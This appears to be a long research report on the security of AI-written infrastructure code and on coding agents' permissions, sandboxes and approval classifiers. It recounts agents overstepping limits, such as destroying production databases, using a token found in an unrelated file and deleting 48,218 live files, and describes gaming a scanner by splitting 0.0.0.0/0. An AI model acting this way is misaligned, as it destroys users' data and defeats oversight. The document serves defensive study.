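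People granted too much access long before they could ask an AI to write policies. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) found that administrators fixing a denial often granted too much access, largely through trial and error, because the error messages gave them too little information. *CloudFix* (2025) describes a common workaround in which an administrator grants every storage action and narrows the policy later. It is easy to forget to narrow the policy once everything works. *Multiview*, a tool for diagnosing such denials, is motivated by the problem that people may not notice an excessive permission until an attacker has used it.

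Yeboah-Duako and Datta analysed 789 public applications that run on AWS and found that they had an average of 418.75 permissions but needed only 1.55. Wildcards account for much of that average, and about half of the applications had no excess permissions. But 18.8% had unneeded permissions that an attacker could use to gain more. The researchers did not separate policies written by people from those written by AI, so their figures are a baseline for current practice and for the kind of public code that models learn from.

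Indirect evidence suggests that correcting errors does not by itself make generated files secure. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing files for CloudFormation, AWS's counterpart to Terraform, and returned any error messages to the model. On the first attempt, Claude 3.5 produced a file that AWS could deploy in 30.2% of the 153 tasks. With up to 25 attempts and some human advice, it succeeded in 98%. Yet only 8.4% of generated files passed a security scan. The feedback did not cover security, so it did not prompt the models to improve it.

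Models can write narrower policies when the request is precise. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) found that models easily produce valid policies for simple requirements, but need carefully structured prompts to produce exact ones. To write such a prompt, a user must already know most of what the policy should contain.

### Measuring rule violations

Researchers usually measure the security of these files with scanners, programs that compare a file with a list of rules, such as "storage must be encrypted". Scanners can flag harmless settings and miss ones that expose something. The approach is older than AI-written infrastructure. In 2019 Akond Rahman, Chris Parnin and Laurie Williams catalogued seven recurring "security smells", or warning signs, in scripts written by people. IaC-Eval, a benchmark from 2024, tested whether models could write Terraform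 that did what the user asked, but not whether it was secure.

Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, gave seven models 17 of IaC-Eval's tasks and checked the resulting files with two scanners, Checkov and Trivy. A file passed Checkov only if it broke none of the AWS rules, and passed Trivy if it had no finding of medium severity or above. The prompts came in three versions. One did not mention security, another gave general advice such as encrypting data and blocking public access, and the most detailed listed the scanners' rules and the settings they required.

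Without security instructions, almost no files passed either scanner. The table shows how four of the models did with the most detailed prompt. The scanner columns include only files that Terraform accepted as valid.

| Model | Valid files, all prompts | Passed Trivy, detailed prompt | Passed Checkov, detailed prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 92.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 79.2% | 1.9% |
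| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 77.8% | 0.8% | 0% |

With the general advice, the number of Claude's files that passed Trivy rose from 4 to 102, and the detailed rules added only 22 more. GPT-5.4 did worse with the detailed rules than with the general advice because it added encrypted logs, and Trivy could not resolve their connections to other parts of the file. Neither the advice nor the rules made much difference to WizardCoder, a small open model.

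The low Checkov scores make the generated files look worse than they are. The two rules that files broke most often require a storage bucket to send event notifications and to keep a copy in another region. A shop that stores product photos may reasonably want neither. A file that breaks only these rules fails the scan, just as a file that opens a database to the internet does.

Shaw ran three scanners on 1,196 files generated by 12 model set-ups, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, and on 634 templates written by people. Among files of similar size, every set-up had between 3.2 and 3.9 times as many findings per resource as the human templates. The gap was widest in files that described a single resource (4.9 times) and was no longer statistically significant in files with 20 or more. Shaw argues that people review small files least, although a long file will still usually contain more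 problems in total.

However, 52 of the 100 task descriptions asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open login port, so the models lost some points for following instructions. Without those tasks, every set-up still had at least 2.4 times the human rate. The human templates came from public collections and were written for different requests.

Shaw's method also undercounted the resources in generated CloudFormation and Kubernetes files (Kubernetes runs programs across many machines according to configuration files). This inflates the number of findings per resource and probably exaggerates the gap for small files. In Terraform, where the counts were most reliable, the models averaged 4.60 findings per resource and people 2.75. File length does not explain that difference, because the generated files were about ten times as long and longer files tend to have fewer findings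 per resource. The evidence favours people, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

Asking the models to reason gave mixed results. On simple tasks, Claude's built-in extended thinking reduced the findings per resource by 13.2%, while an instruction to think step by step made no measurable difference.

In real projects, the gap between agents and people may be smaller. Barrak and colleagues paired 2,645 agent-written Terraform changes with human ones from the same projects and looked for signs of waste, such as oversized servers. Agents introduced them in 10.4% of cases and people in 10.3%. The study measured waste rather than security flaws, but unlike the benchmarks, it compared actual changes to existing systems.

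None of the security studies covers the newest models that researchers have tested on application code, such as Claude Opus 5.5, so current rates may well be lower.

### Repairing what a scanner finds

A user who cannot judge a file can still give the scanner's report to the AI. When Vargas and colleagues did this, 61.4% of GPT-5.4's revised files passed Trivy, compared with 17.7% of its first drafts. Checkov was harder to pass. Claude Opus 4's pass rate rose from 8.5% to 20.8%, and five of the seven models stayed below 4%.

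*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) asked three older models to repair one finding at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite removed the finding in 83.3% of 96 repairs, but only 10.4% of the repaired files passed every Checkov rule. Passing every rule is a harsh test, since the prompt told the model to leave everything else alone. More worryingly, 10 of 23 correct repairs to specially prepared files introduced a new finding. A user who repairs findings one by one may therefore have to keep scanning.

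Software can catch some of the mistakes AI makes when it repairs configuration files. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) found that AI corrections worked well when a program checked them against Kubernetes' formal rules for valid files. It also found that critical security mistakes can persist as projects mature, even while operational problems decline. *GenSIaC* (2025) instead provides training examples meant to help models recognise insecure settings.

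A repair can also pass a scanner's check without removing the danger. Suppose the scanner looks only for the text `0.0.0.0/0` in firewall rules. An AI could replace the open rule with two rules, one for `0.0.0.0/1` and one for `128.0.0.0/1`. Each admits half of all internet addresses, so together they still admit everyone, but the scanner would report nothing.

### The deleted course database

On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the database of the course platform DataTalks.Club, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. He knows Terraform well enough to teach it, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

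In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev explains that he wanted to move another website to AWS. To save perhaps five to ten dollars a month, he added it to the Terraform set-up that ran the course platform, although Claude Code advised him to keep them separate. He had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing system and planned to build everything again.

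Grigorev let Claude run `plan` and then `apply`. He noticed that the list of new resources was far too long and stopped Claude, but it had already created some of them. He told it to find and delete only these duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. Claude unpacked the folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the whole course platform.

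Claude then suggested `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. This sounded logical, and he did not stop it. But `terraform destroy` deletes every resource recorded in the state file. The command ran with the old state file, which listed the course platform, instead of the one from an hour earlier, which did not. It therefore removed the database, the network and the servers.

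What `terraform destroy` deletes depends on a file that the command doesn't name, so reading the command would not have helped. Terraform normally lists what it is about to delete and waits for a "yes", and reading that list would have helped. But Grigorev's timeline refers to an "auto-approve" command, and that option skips the wait.

Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. The damage also depended on an account that could delete both the live system and its automatic backups. Grigorev could not have recovered the data himself. AWS support found a copy that he could not see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows.

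Grigorev blamed himself for treating `plan`, `apply` and `destroy` as jobs he could delegate. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself. He also keeps backups outside Terraform, checks every night that one can be restored, and stores the state file where every computer can use it.

### The Kiro disruption

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, went down in one region. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was involved. According to TechTarget's account of the report, an anonymous source said Kiro had decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

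Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that a single role was misconfigured and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. According to Amazon, the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, no customer had contacted it about the problem, and the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS was false. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* adds that the region was in mainland China and that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

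The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon does not dispute in its reply that an agent ran the deletion. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, cites employees who said that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval. The deletion probably required both the agent's choice and the excessive permissions.

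Amazon is right that a narrower role would have prevented the disruption, whoever gave the command. But an engineer with too many permissions may go years without deleting a live system, because most engineers would hesitate. If an agent is more willing to delete and rebuild, the same role becomes more dangerous. Neither account shows that AI wrote the faulty role. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

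### A missing line in a packaging file

A configuration mistake can also publish source code. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm and accidentally included a 59.8 MB source map, a file developers use to trace a finished program back to its original code. The file contained about 512,000 lines of that original code.

In *VibeGuard*, Xie (2026) attributes the leak to a missing or incomplete `.npmignore`, the file that lists what to leave out of a package, and to a bug in another tool that produced the source map. Xie presents the leak as a failure of vibe coding because the head of Claude Code's development had said that Claude Code wrote all of his contributions to it. This does not show that an AI wrote the packaging settings, or that a person would have done better.

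The leak is still a clear example of a configuration file having an effect because of what it leaves out. The program worked, the missing exclusion would not have made its tests fail, and it left nothing in the code for a reviewer to notice. Anthropic could publish a corrected version but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

Xie built a tool that inspects a package just before publication and blocks it if it contains private keys, source maps with code inside, or similar files. It found every planted problem in seven test projects and passed a clean one. Xie designed the test projects around the kinds of problem the tool looks for, so real packages would be harder. A developer can also run `npm pack --dry-run` to list the files npm would publish, without publishing them.

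### What a hurried reader misses in a plan

That list and Terraform's plan are both previews, like the one Bostrom's cautious genie would give before acting. Their important advantage over an AI's explanation is that another program works them out from the files. If the AI misunderstands its own configuration, the plan will still show the changes Terraform would make. The user loses this advantage by reading only the agent's summary of the plan.

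A plan shows what Terraform will create, change or delete, and ends with a line such as this:

`Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.`

If a scanner reports that the shop's database is not encrypted, the AI may add `storage_encrypted = true`. AWS cannot turn on encryption for an existing database, so Terraform plans to delete the database and create an empty, encrypted one. The plan marks the entry with `-/+` and the words "forces replacement". A reader who expects a small security improvement may see one addition and one deletion and assume they cancel out.

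Overly broad access is even easier to miss in a plan. Changing a firewall rule from one address to `0.0.0.0/0`, which covers every IPv4 address, appears as a single change with nothing to destroy. A new policy with two asterisks appears as one addition, just like a policy that permits a single action. The plan shows the policy's text but not the access it grants.

Long plans make this harder. Barrak and colleagues found that agents' pull requests were about four times as large as people's. Maintainers seemed somewhat wary of them, since they merged openly agent-written changes 8.4 percentage points less often than human changes of the same type in the same project. A plan also depends on the state file. Grigorev's first plan was correct for a system in which nothing existed, and he could tell it was wrong only because he knew what he already had.

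A good plan also doesn't guarantee that the change will succeed. Zhang and colleagues report that 42.7% of the CloudFormation files that passed validation failed when AWS tried to deploy them. They also note that Terraform has no built-in way to roll back a failed change, so it can stop halfway and leave someone to clean up.

Automated checks make up for some of this because they cover every line, whereas a tired reviewer may skip to the last one. A company can scan every file before `apply` and reject any that opens port 22 to the whole internet, even if neither the user nor the reviewer knows what port 22 is. It can also check the plan and reject any that deletes a database. The first check would not have helped Grigorev, whose configuration was not the problem, but the second might have if it also covered `destroy`.

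Companies need to choose the rules carefully. A company that required Claude Opus 4's files to pass every Checkov rule would have rejected more than three quarters of them even with the detailed prompt, many for lacking features nobody needed. Engineers who get constant false alarms learn to add exceptions, and an AI asked to make the check pass can add them too.

Deletion protection makes AWS refuse to delete a database until someone turns the setting off, so it works even when nobody reads the plan. Grigorev has since enabled it in both Terraform and AWS. He points out that anyone with the right permissions can still remove it with a command. If AWS refuses an agent's request to delete a database, the agent may run that command, unless its account lacks the permission.

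## Approving an agent's commands

A coding agent, such as the one that ran Grigorev's `terraform destroy`, repeatedly gets a command from a language model, runs it and returns the output to the model. It can also ask the user for permission before running each command.

Suppose someone asks an agent to free space on a full disk. The agent proposes `du -sh ~/.cache`, which reports the size of the cache folder, and the user presses a key to allow it. The folder takes up 40 GB, so the agent proposes `rm -r ~/.cache`, which deletes the folder, and the user presses the same key to allow it.

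With a chatbot, the user has to copy each command, switch to the terminal, paste the command and press Enter. These steps don't require understanding the command, but they take a few seconds and make it obvious who is running it. With an agent, the user only has to press a key to approve a command, and refusing can take more effort because the user has to say what to do instead. The requests also come much more often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts.

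### From asking every time to never asking

Users can choose how often an agent asks. Claude Code has four main settings, apart from its sandbox.

| Setting | What runs without asking the user |
| --- | --- |
| Manual approval | Reading and searching files |
| List of permitted commands | Also any command that matches a rule on the list |
| Automatic review ("auto mode") | Also anything that a second AI model does not block |
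| Bypass | Everything |

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, by default, Claude Code originally needed the user's approval for every file write and shell command. A user who tires of this can add rules that allow some actions without asking. A rule might be narrow and allow only a code formatter, or it might allow any Python program, which permits almost anything, including deleting files.

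According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule for shell commands by June 2026, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making automatic review the default for individual and team subscribers. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes Auto-review, a similar setting in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which a separate agent gives the approval.

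According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewing model, or classifier, sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. A quick check flags anything doubtful, and a slower one reviews what was flagged. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

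In an early test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change has not explicitly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

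### How often people say yes

Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and gave a figure of 97% in its August article. These percentages cover only the prompts users saw. Someone who had already allowed all Python programs would no longer get a prompt for them.

Anthropic also studied how users' habits change with experience, in a February 2026 report reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to Blockchain News, new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

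So experienced users seem to check fewer commands in advance and rely more on watching the agent work. The report notes that part of the change may be that they have found the settings they prefer. People who dislike working with agents are also less likely to reach 750 sessions.

Watching an agent can work well when it spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, because there is time to stop it and most of the work is easy to discard. Watching helps much less against a single command that deletes a database.

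### Careful with code, less careful with commands

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common safeguard, used by 63% of them, was to require approval or a warning before risky actions. Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line code review could not keep up with what agents produce.

The survey also asked how often people approved seven types of action without looking closely. 64% of respondents often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Someone who often approves web searches without looking closely but checks every deletion would count towards the 64%, and that may be a sensible way to divide one's attention.

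Developers who were careful with an agent's code were hardly more careful with its commands. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could be due to chance.

One reason may be that reviewing code and approving a command are different jobs. Code stays in a file, where a developer can reread it and a colleague can look at it later. A developer approving a command has to predict what it will do, usually in the middle of other work, and the command may leave no trace in the finished code. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would have had no systematic record to review.

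Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) looked more closely at four of the seven types, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how much and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who know agents well prefer to watch them work, but the survey can't show this. It also relies on self-reports, which may be too flattering.

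### Inattention or good proposals

Careful people would approve 97% of an agent's commands if the other 3% were unacceptable, so a 97% approval rate isn't evidence of carelessness by itself. If one command in a hundred is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and someone who never looks approves 100%, which makes the overall rate a poor measure of attention. The share of bad commands that people approve is a better measure.

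Anthropic measured this by hiring 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

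About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with only about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This suggests that attention wears off, since people don't forget what a deletion command means in an afternoon. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

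The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Some may not have recognised the danger. Anthropic was arguing for its own classifier, which is another reason to want an independent repeat. Still, these problems would have to be severe to fully explain an 86% failure rate on commands chosen to be clearly dangerous.

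The earlier example of a user who rejects 90% of harmful commands now looks optimistic. Suppose one in 100 proposed commands is harmful, and a user refuses 13.6% of the harmful commands and 3% of the rest. About one in 112 of the commands that run is then harmful, so this user, despite answering every prompt, is hardly safer than someone who approves them all.

Evidence also suggests that agents mostly propose acceptable actions. At Gusto, a company that uses automatic review, only about 10% of sessions contained at least one blocked action. The two explanations are compatible, because people who have seen hundreds of harmless requests have little reason to expect the next one to be harmful.

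Users do, however, reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to achieve, so people may find it easier to judge than a command. They may also disagree with plans more often, because there are many reasonable ways to build a feature but usually only one obvious way to list a folder.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically reviewed ones. This result agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because people may choose manual approval for riskier work, and an AI model graded the harm.

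As with reading code, a better test would record what developers do in their own projects. Independent reviewers who did not know the users' decisions could judge whether each command was acceptable. If users approved acceptable and unacceptable commands at the same rate, they were not really checking. If they refused most of the unacceptable ones, the high overall approval rate would reflect good proposals. Researchers could also plant harmless stand-ins for dangerous commands at random points to see whether users' attention falls during a session.

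### A clean-up script and 614 links

In some cases, even an attentive user could easily approve a disastrous command. In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, and nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

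The developer was repairing software that analyses historical stock-option prices. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), Claude was to copy the necessary files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the developer's name for a test copy of the project.

Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, explains that an existing script could not update the mirror in place, so Claude wrote a new one to delete the old mirror first. But the mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk.

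Suppose `mirror\prices` is a junction, a link that leads to `live\prices`. Both paths open the same set of files. A safe script would remove the link and leave the files alone. Claude's script followed the link and deleted the files there. It deleted 55,550 files in all, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror.

This is why the command looked harmless. The developer had asked for a new mirror, deleting the old one was a reasonable first step, and the script targeted the right folder. To see the danger, a reader would have had to know that the old mirror contained junctions and notice that the script treated them like folders. Guillemot's agent had spotted a similar danger from links before its own safeguard failed.

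The classifier might have missed it too. In the design as Anthropic first described it, the classifier does not receive the output of earlier commands, so it would not have received a listing that marked the folders as links. Anthropic calls it an honest mistake when an agent misjudges how much its action will affect.

Antipov does not say whether the developer approved the script or had turned approval off. The script could delete anything in the live project, and Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not run directly on Windows. The deletion also damaged the project's local history, which could otherwise have restored the files. The history still listed thousands of file names but had lost their contents, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. Claude did not report that it had broken something until the script had finished.

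### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings and customers. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day. Railway, which hosted the database, responded with its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

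The agent was working in the staging environment, a separate set-up for trying out changes. When a credential did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage area that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access token in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a single request, whose important part was this:

`volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")`

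Crane does not say which approval setting Cursor was using, but a prompt showing this request might not have helped much. Although the word "Delete" is a clear warning, the volume's identifier is a string of letters and digits that doesn't show whether the volume is in staging or the live system. A user who believed the agent was working in staging could have read every character and still approved the request.

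Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services, and did not know that it could also delete databases. Railway confirms that the token had the widest possible access, covering the whole account. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one for a single project or environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

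A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But PocketOS probably needed to manage web addresses on its live system, and a token for that system might still have been able to delete its database. Limiting the token to managing web addresses, as least privilege requires, would have been safer.

Crane later asked the agent to explain itself, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. He calls this reply a confession and treats it as evidence of which rules the agent broke. The reply shows that the rules were in the agent's instructions, but it's weaker evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything afterward.

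At first the loss seemed permanent. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo deleting a volume, but the older interface the agent used deleted it immediately. The ordinary backups seemed to be gone too, so PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. Railway then recovered the data from separate disaster backups. Crane and Railway's chief executive both confirmed the recovery to ABC News, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

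Crane wants services to demand a confirmation that an agent cannot give, such as a reply to a text message. This would bring a person back into the decision, but it would help only if the message said what the deletion would destroy. Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to the interface the agent had used. The delay works even if nobody reads anything beforehand, as long as someone notices the loss within two days.

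### Asking fewer and clearer questions

When Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about what would make them give agents more freedom, 59% of the 175 usable answers mentioned limits on what an agent can do, a clearer view of its actions, or a way to undo them. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents carry out low-risk actions without asking, request approval for risky ones, and never take some actions.

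They also suggest that a prompt should preview which files or resources an action will change. For the clean-up script, the preview could have read "55,550 files, including 48,218 outside the mirror". The developer could then have seen that something was wrong without knowing what a junction is. At PocketOS, the words "live customer database" would have been far more useful than an identifier. But as with a Terraform plan, a program other than the model would have to produce these previews, because in both incidents the agent was mistaken about what it was deleting. Nobody has yet shown that such previews improve people's decisions, and Wu and colleagues list this as a hypothesis to test.

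Fewer prompts might let people give each one more attention. However, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the less often an automated system fails, the less practice its operators get at catching the failures that remain. A developer who sees one prompt a week may read it carefully and still not know what to look for. Anthropic nevertheless advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even when automatic review is on.

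## Limiting or proving what a program can do before it runs

Limits on a program can protect people who cannot judge its code. A sandbox keeps the program away from most of the computer, a snapshot lets the user undo its changes, and a proof can show before the first run that the program will obey a particular rule.

### Why no scanner can judge every program

The simplest protection would be a scanner that reads any script and correctly reports whether running it would delete the home directory. Suppose somebody builds one and gives it this script:

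```
./calculate
rm -rf ~
```

Here `calculate` stands for any program that only does arithmetic. The shell reaches the deletion only if the calculation finishes, so the scanner has to determine whether it ever does. The scanner must do this for any calculation that might be in the first line, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can. Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, generalises the result to any yes-or-no question about what programs do when they run. Unless the answer is the same for all programs, no scanner can answer the question correctly for every one.

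The theorem still allows a scanner that rejects any script it can't prove safe. Such a scanner could approve `echo hello`, which only prints a word, and reject the script above without working out whether the calculation ends. It would reject some harmless scripts but never approve one that deletes the home directory. The theorem rules out only a single method that settles the question for every program, so it is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe.

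Reading source code also has a limit, because a compiler can turn clean source code into a harmful program. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described doing this to Unix, the operating system he helped create. He changed a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this change, so he added a second one, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete both from the source code, and every new compiler would still contain them. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

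A proof about source code holds for the running program only if the compiler translated the code correctly. The user doesn't have to trust the compiler if the proof is about the machine code that the processor runs. The user still has to trust the hardware and the program that checks the proof, but that program can be far smaller than a compiler.

### What a sandbox blocks

A sandbox limits which files a program can read or change, which network addresses it can contact, and which credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) it can use. The operating system usually enforces these limits while the program runs, so nobody has to predict what the program will do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. If file access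 were unrestricted instead, the agent could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

The two leading coding agents have opposite defaults. The table combines Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 with OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* from June.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The working folder and temporary folders |
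| Network access for sandboxed commands | Needs approval for each new domain | None |
| On Windows itself | No sandbox | A Windows sandbox |

The cloud version of Codex runs in containers on OpenAI's machines. It removes stored secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user allows internet access.

Even when it is on, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, so Claude's own file-editing tools run outside it. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The user normally has to approve the retry, but in bypass mode it runs without a prompt. Users can forbid these retries. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* advises anyone who wants a single boundary around everything to run all of Claude Code in a container. Neither company's sandbox covers a command that someone copies from a chatbot into an ordinary terminal.

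### When the task needs the real files

A sandbox is easy to use when a task needs little access to anything outside the sandbox. A script that draws a chart only has to read one data file and save an image. But a script that frees disk space has to delete real files, and a sandbox that lets it delete the cache can't distinguish the cached files the user will miss from the rest. Running the script on a copy of the disk wouldn't free any space on the real one.

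Tasks carried out on other people's computers are even harder to sandbox. Grigorev wanted Claude to change servers at AWS, so a sandbox on the laptop would have had to let Claude contact AWS with the right credentials. AWS would then have carried out `terraform destroy` as usual.

Users can exempt a troublesome tool from Claude Code's sandbox, but the exemption may allow more than they expect. Anthropic gives the example of `docker compose`, which starts programs specified in a file in the project folder. Claude can write that file inside the sandbox and then run the exempted tool outside it, with the user's full access.

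Narrow exceptions to a general access rule give up less than broad ones. OpenAI lets Codex users make particular files unreadable, such as those holding secrets. A similar rule could have kept the PocketOS agent from finding its token. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* reports that when the company's own staff use Codex, it allows expected network destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

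### Snapshots and undo

A snapshot is a saved copy of a folder, disk or database as it was at one moment. Snapshots are most useful when a script has to work on real files, where a sandbox helps least, because the user can restore any file the script should have left alone. OpenAI advises Codex users to commit their work often for this reason. By default, Codex's sandbox also makes the project's Git history read-only. This matters because a snapshot offers no protection if the program can delete it along with the original, as happened with Grigorev's automatic backups.

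Other effects leave the computer, and restoring a snapshot can't undo them. It may remove an email from the sender's outbox, but the recipient still has it. Nor can it take back a leaked secret or a payment to a stranger. A delay can help with some of these, as Railway's 48-hour delay did with deleted volumes. For example, a mail program can hold a message for a few minutes before sending it.

Snapshots and network limits therefore work well together, because a user can undo most of what a script does if it has no network access and can't change or delete the snapshot. For programs, the 2012 advice to prefer reversible answers mostly means preferring those that change files but send nothing over the network.

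### Proof-carrying code

Sandboxes stop a forbidden action when the program attempts it, which may be halfway through a job. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed a method, proof-carrying code, for establishing before a program runs that it will not attempt such an action. They were concerned with small programs that applications install in the kernel, the core of an operating system, where one mistake can damage the rest of the system.

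1. The owner of the computer publishes a safety rule in formal logic, along with the facts that a proof may take for granted.
2. The supplier writes the program and derives from it, instruction by instruction, a statement of what must be true for it to obey the rule. The supplier then proves that statement and delivers the program and the proof together.
3. The owner's computer derives the statement again from the program it received, and a small checker tests whether the proof establishes it.
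4. If the proof is valid, the computer runs the program with no further checks. Otherwise it refuses.

The third step makes it safe to accept a program from a stranger. If someone alters the program on the way, the statement will normally change too, and the old proof will no longer prove it. An altered program can be accepted only if it also obeys the rule. A digital signature doesn't assure this because, as Necula and Lee point out, people can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

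They tried the method on four packet filters, programs that inspect incoming network data and decide whether an application should receive it. The rule let a filter read only the data and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. The filters had 8 to 47 instructions. Checking each proof took about 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds, and afterwards the filters ran about ten times as fast as those in the standard system, which tested every step as the filter ran. The checker was about five pages of C code.

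Finding the proofs was the hard part. A simple automatic prover, which Necula and Lee called a toy, needed 5 to 10 seconds for a packet filter. For a 39-instruction program with a loop, they had to write by hand a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. In line with Rice's theorem, no method finds a proof for every safe program, so the computer will reject some safe programs. The supplier can often avoid a rejection by adding a test to the program that makes the proof easier.

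### A script confined to one folder

Suppose Ana wants small copies of her photographs and gets this simplified script from an AI:

```
for name in files_in("/home/ana/photos"):
    write("/home/ana/small/" + name, shrink(name))
```

Her rule is that a program may write only inside `/home/ana/small`. The script has one instruction that writes, so we need to prove only that, for every name `files_in` can return, `/home/ana/small/` followed by that name is a place inside `/home/ana/small`.

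One fact that Ana's computer supplies is that `files_in` returns plain file names, which never contain a slash and are never `..`, the notation for the folder above. Another is that adding a plain name to a folder's path gives an item in that folder. The statement follows from these two facts, so the checker accepts the script. Ana has not read the script, and the statement holds whether or not the AI that wrote it was honest.

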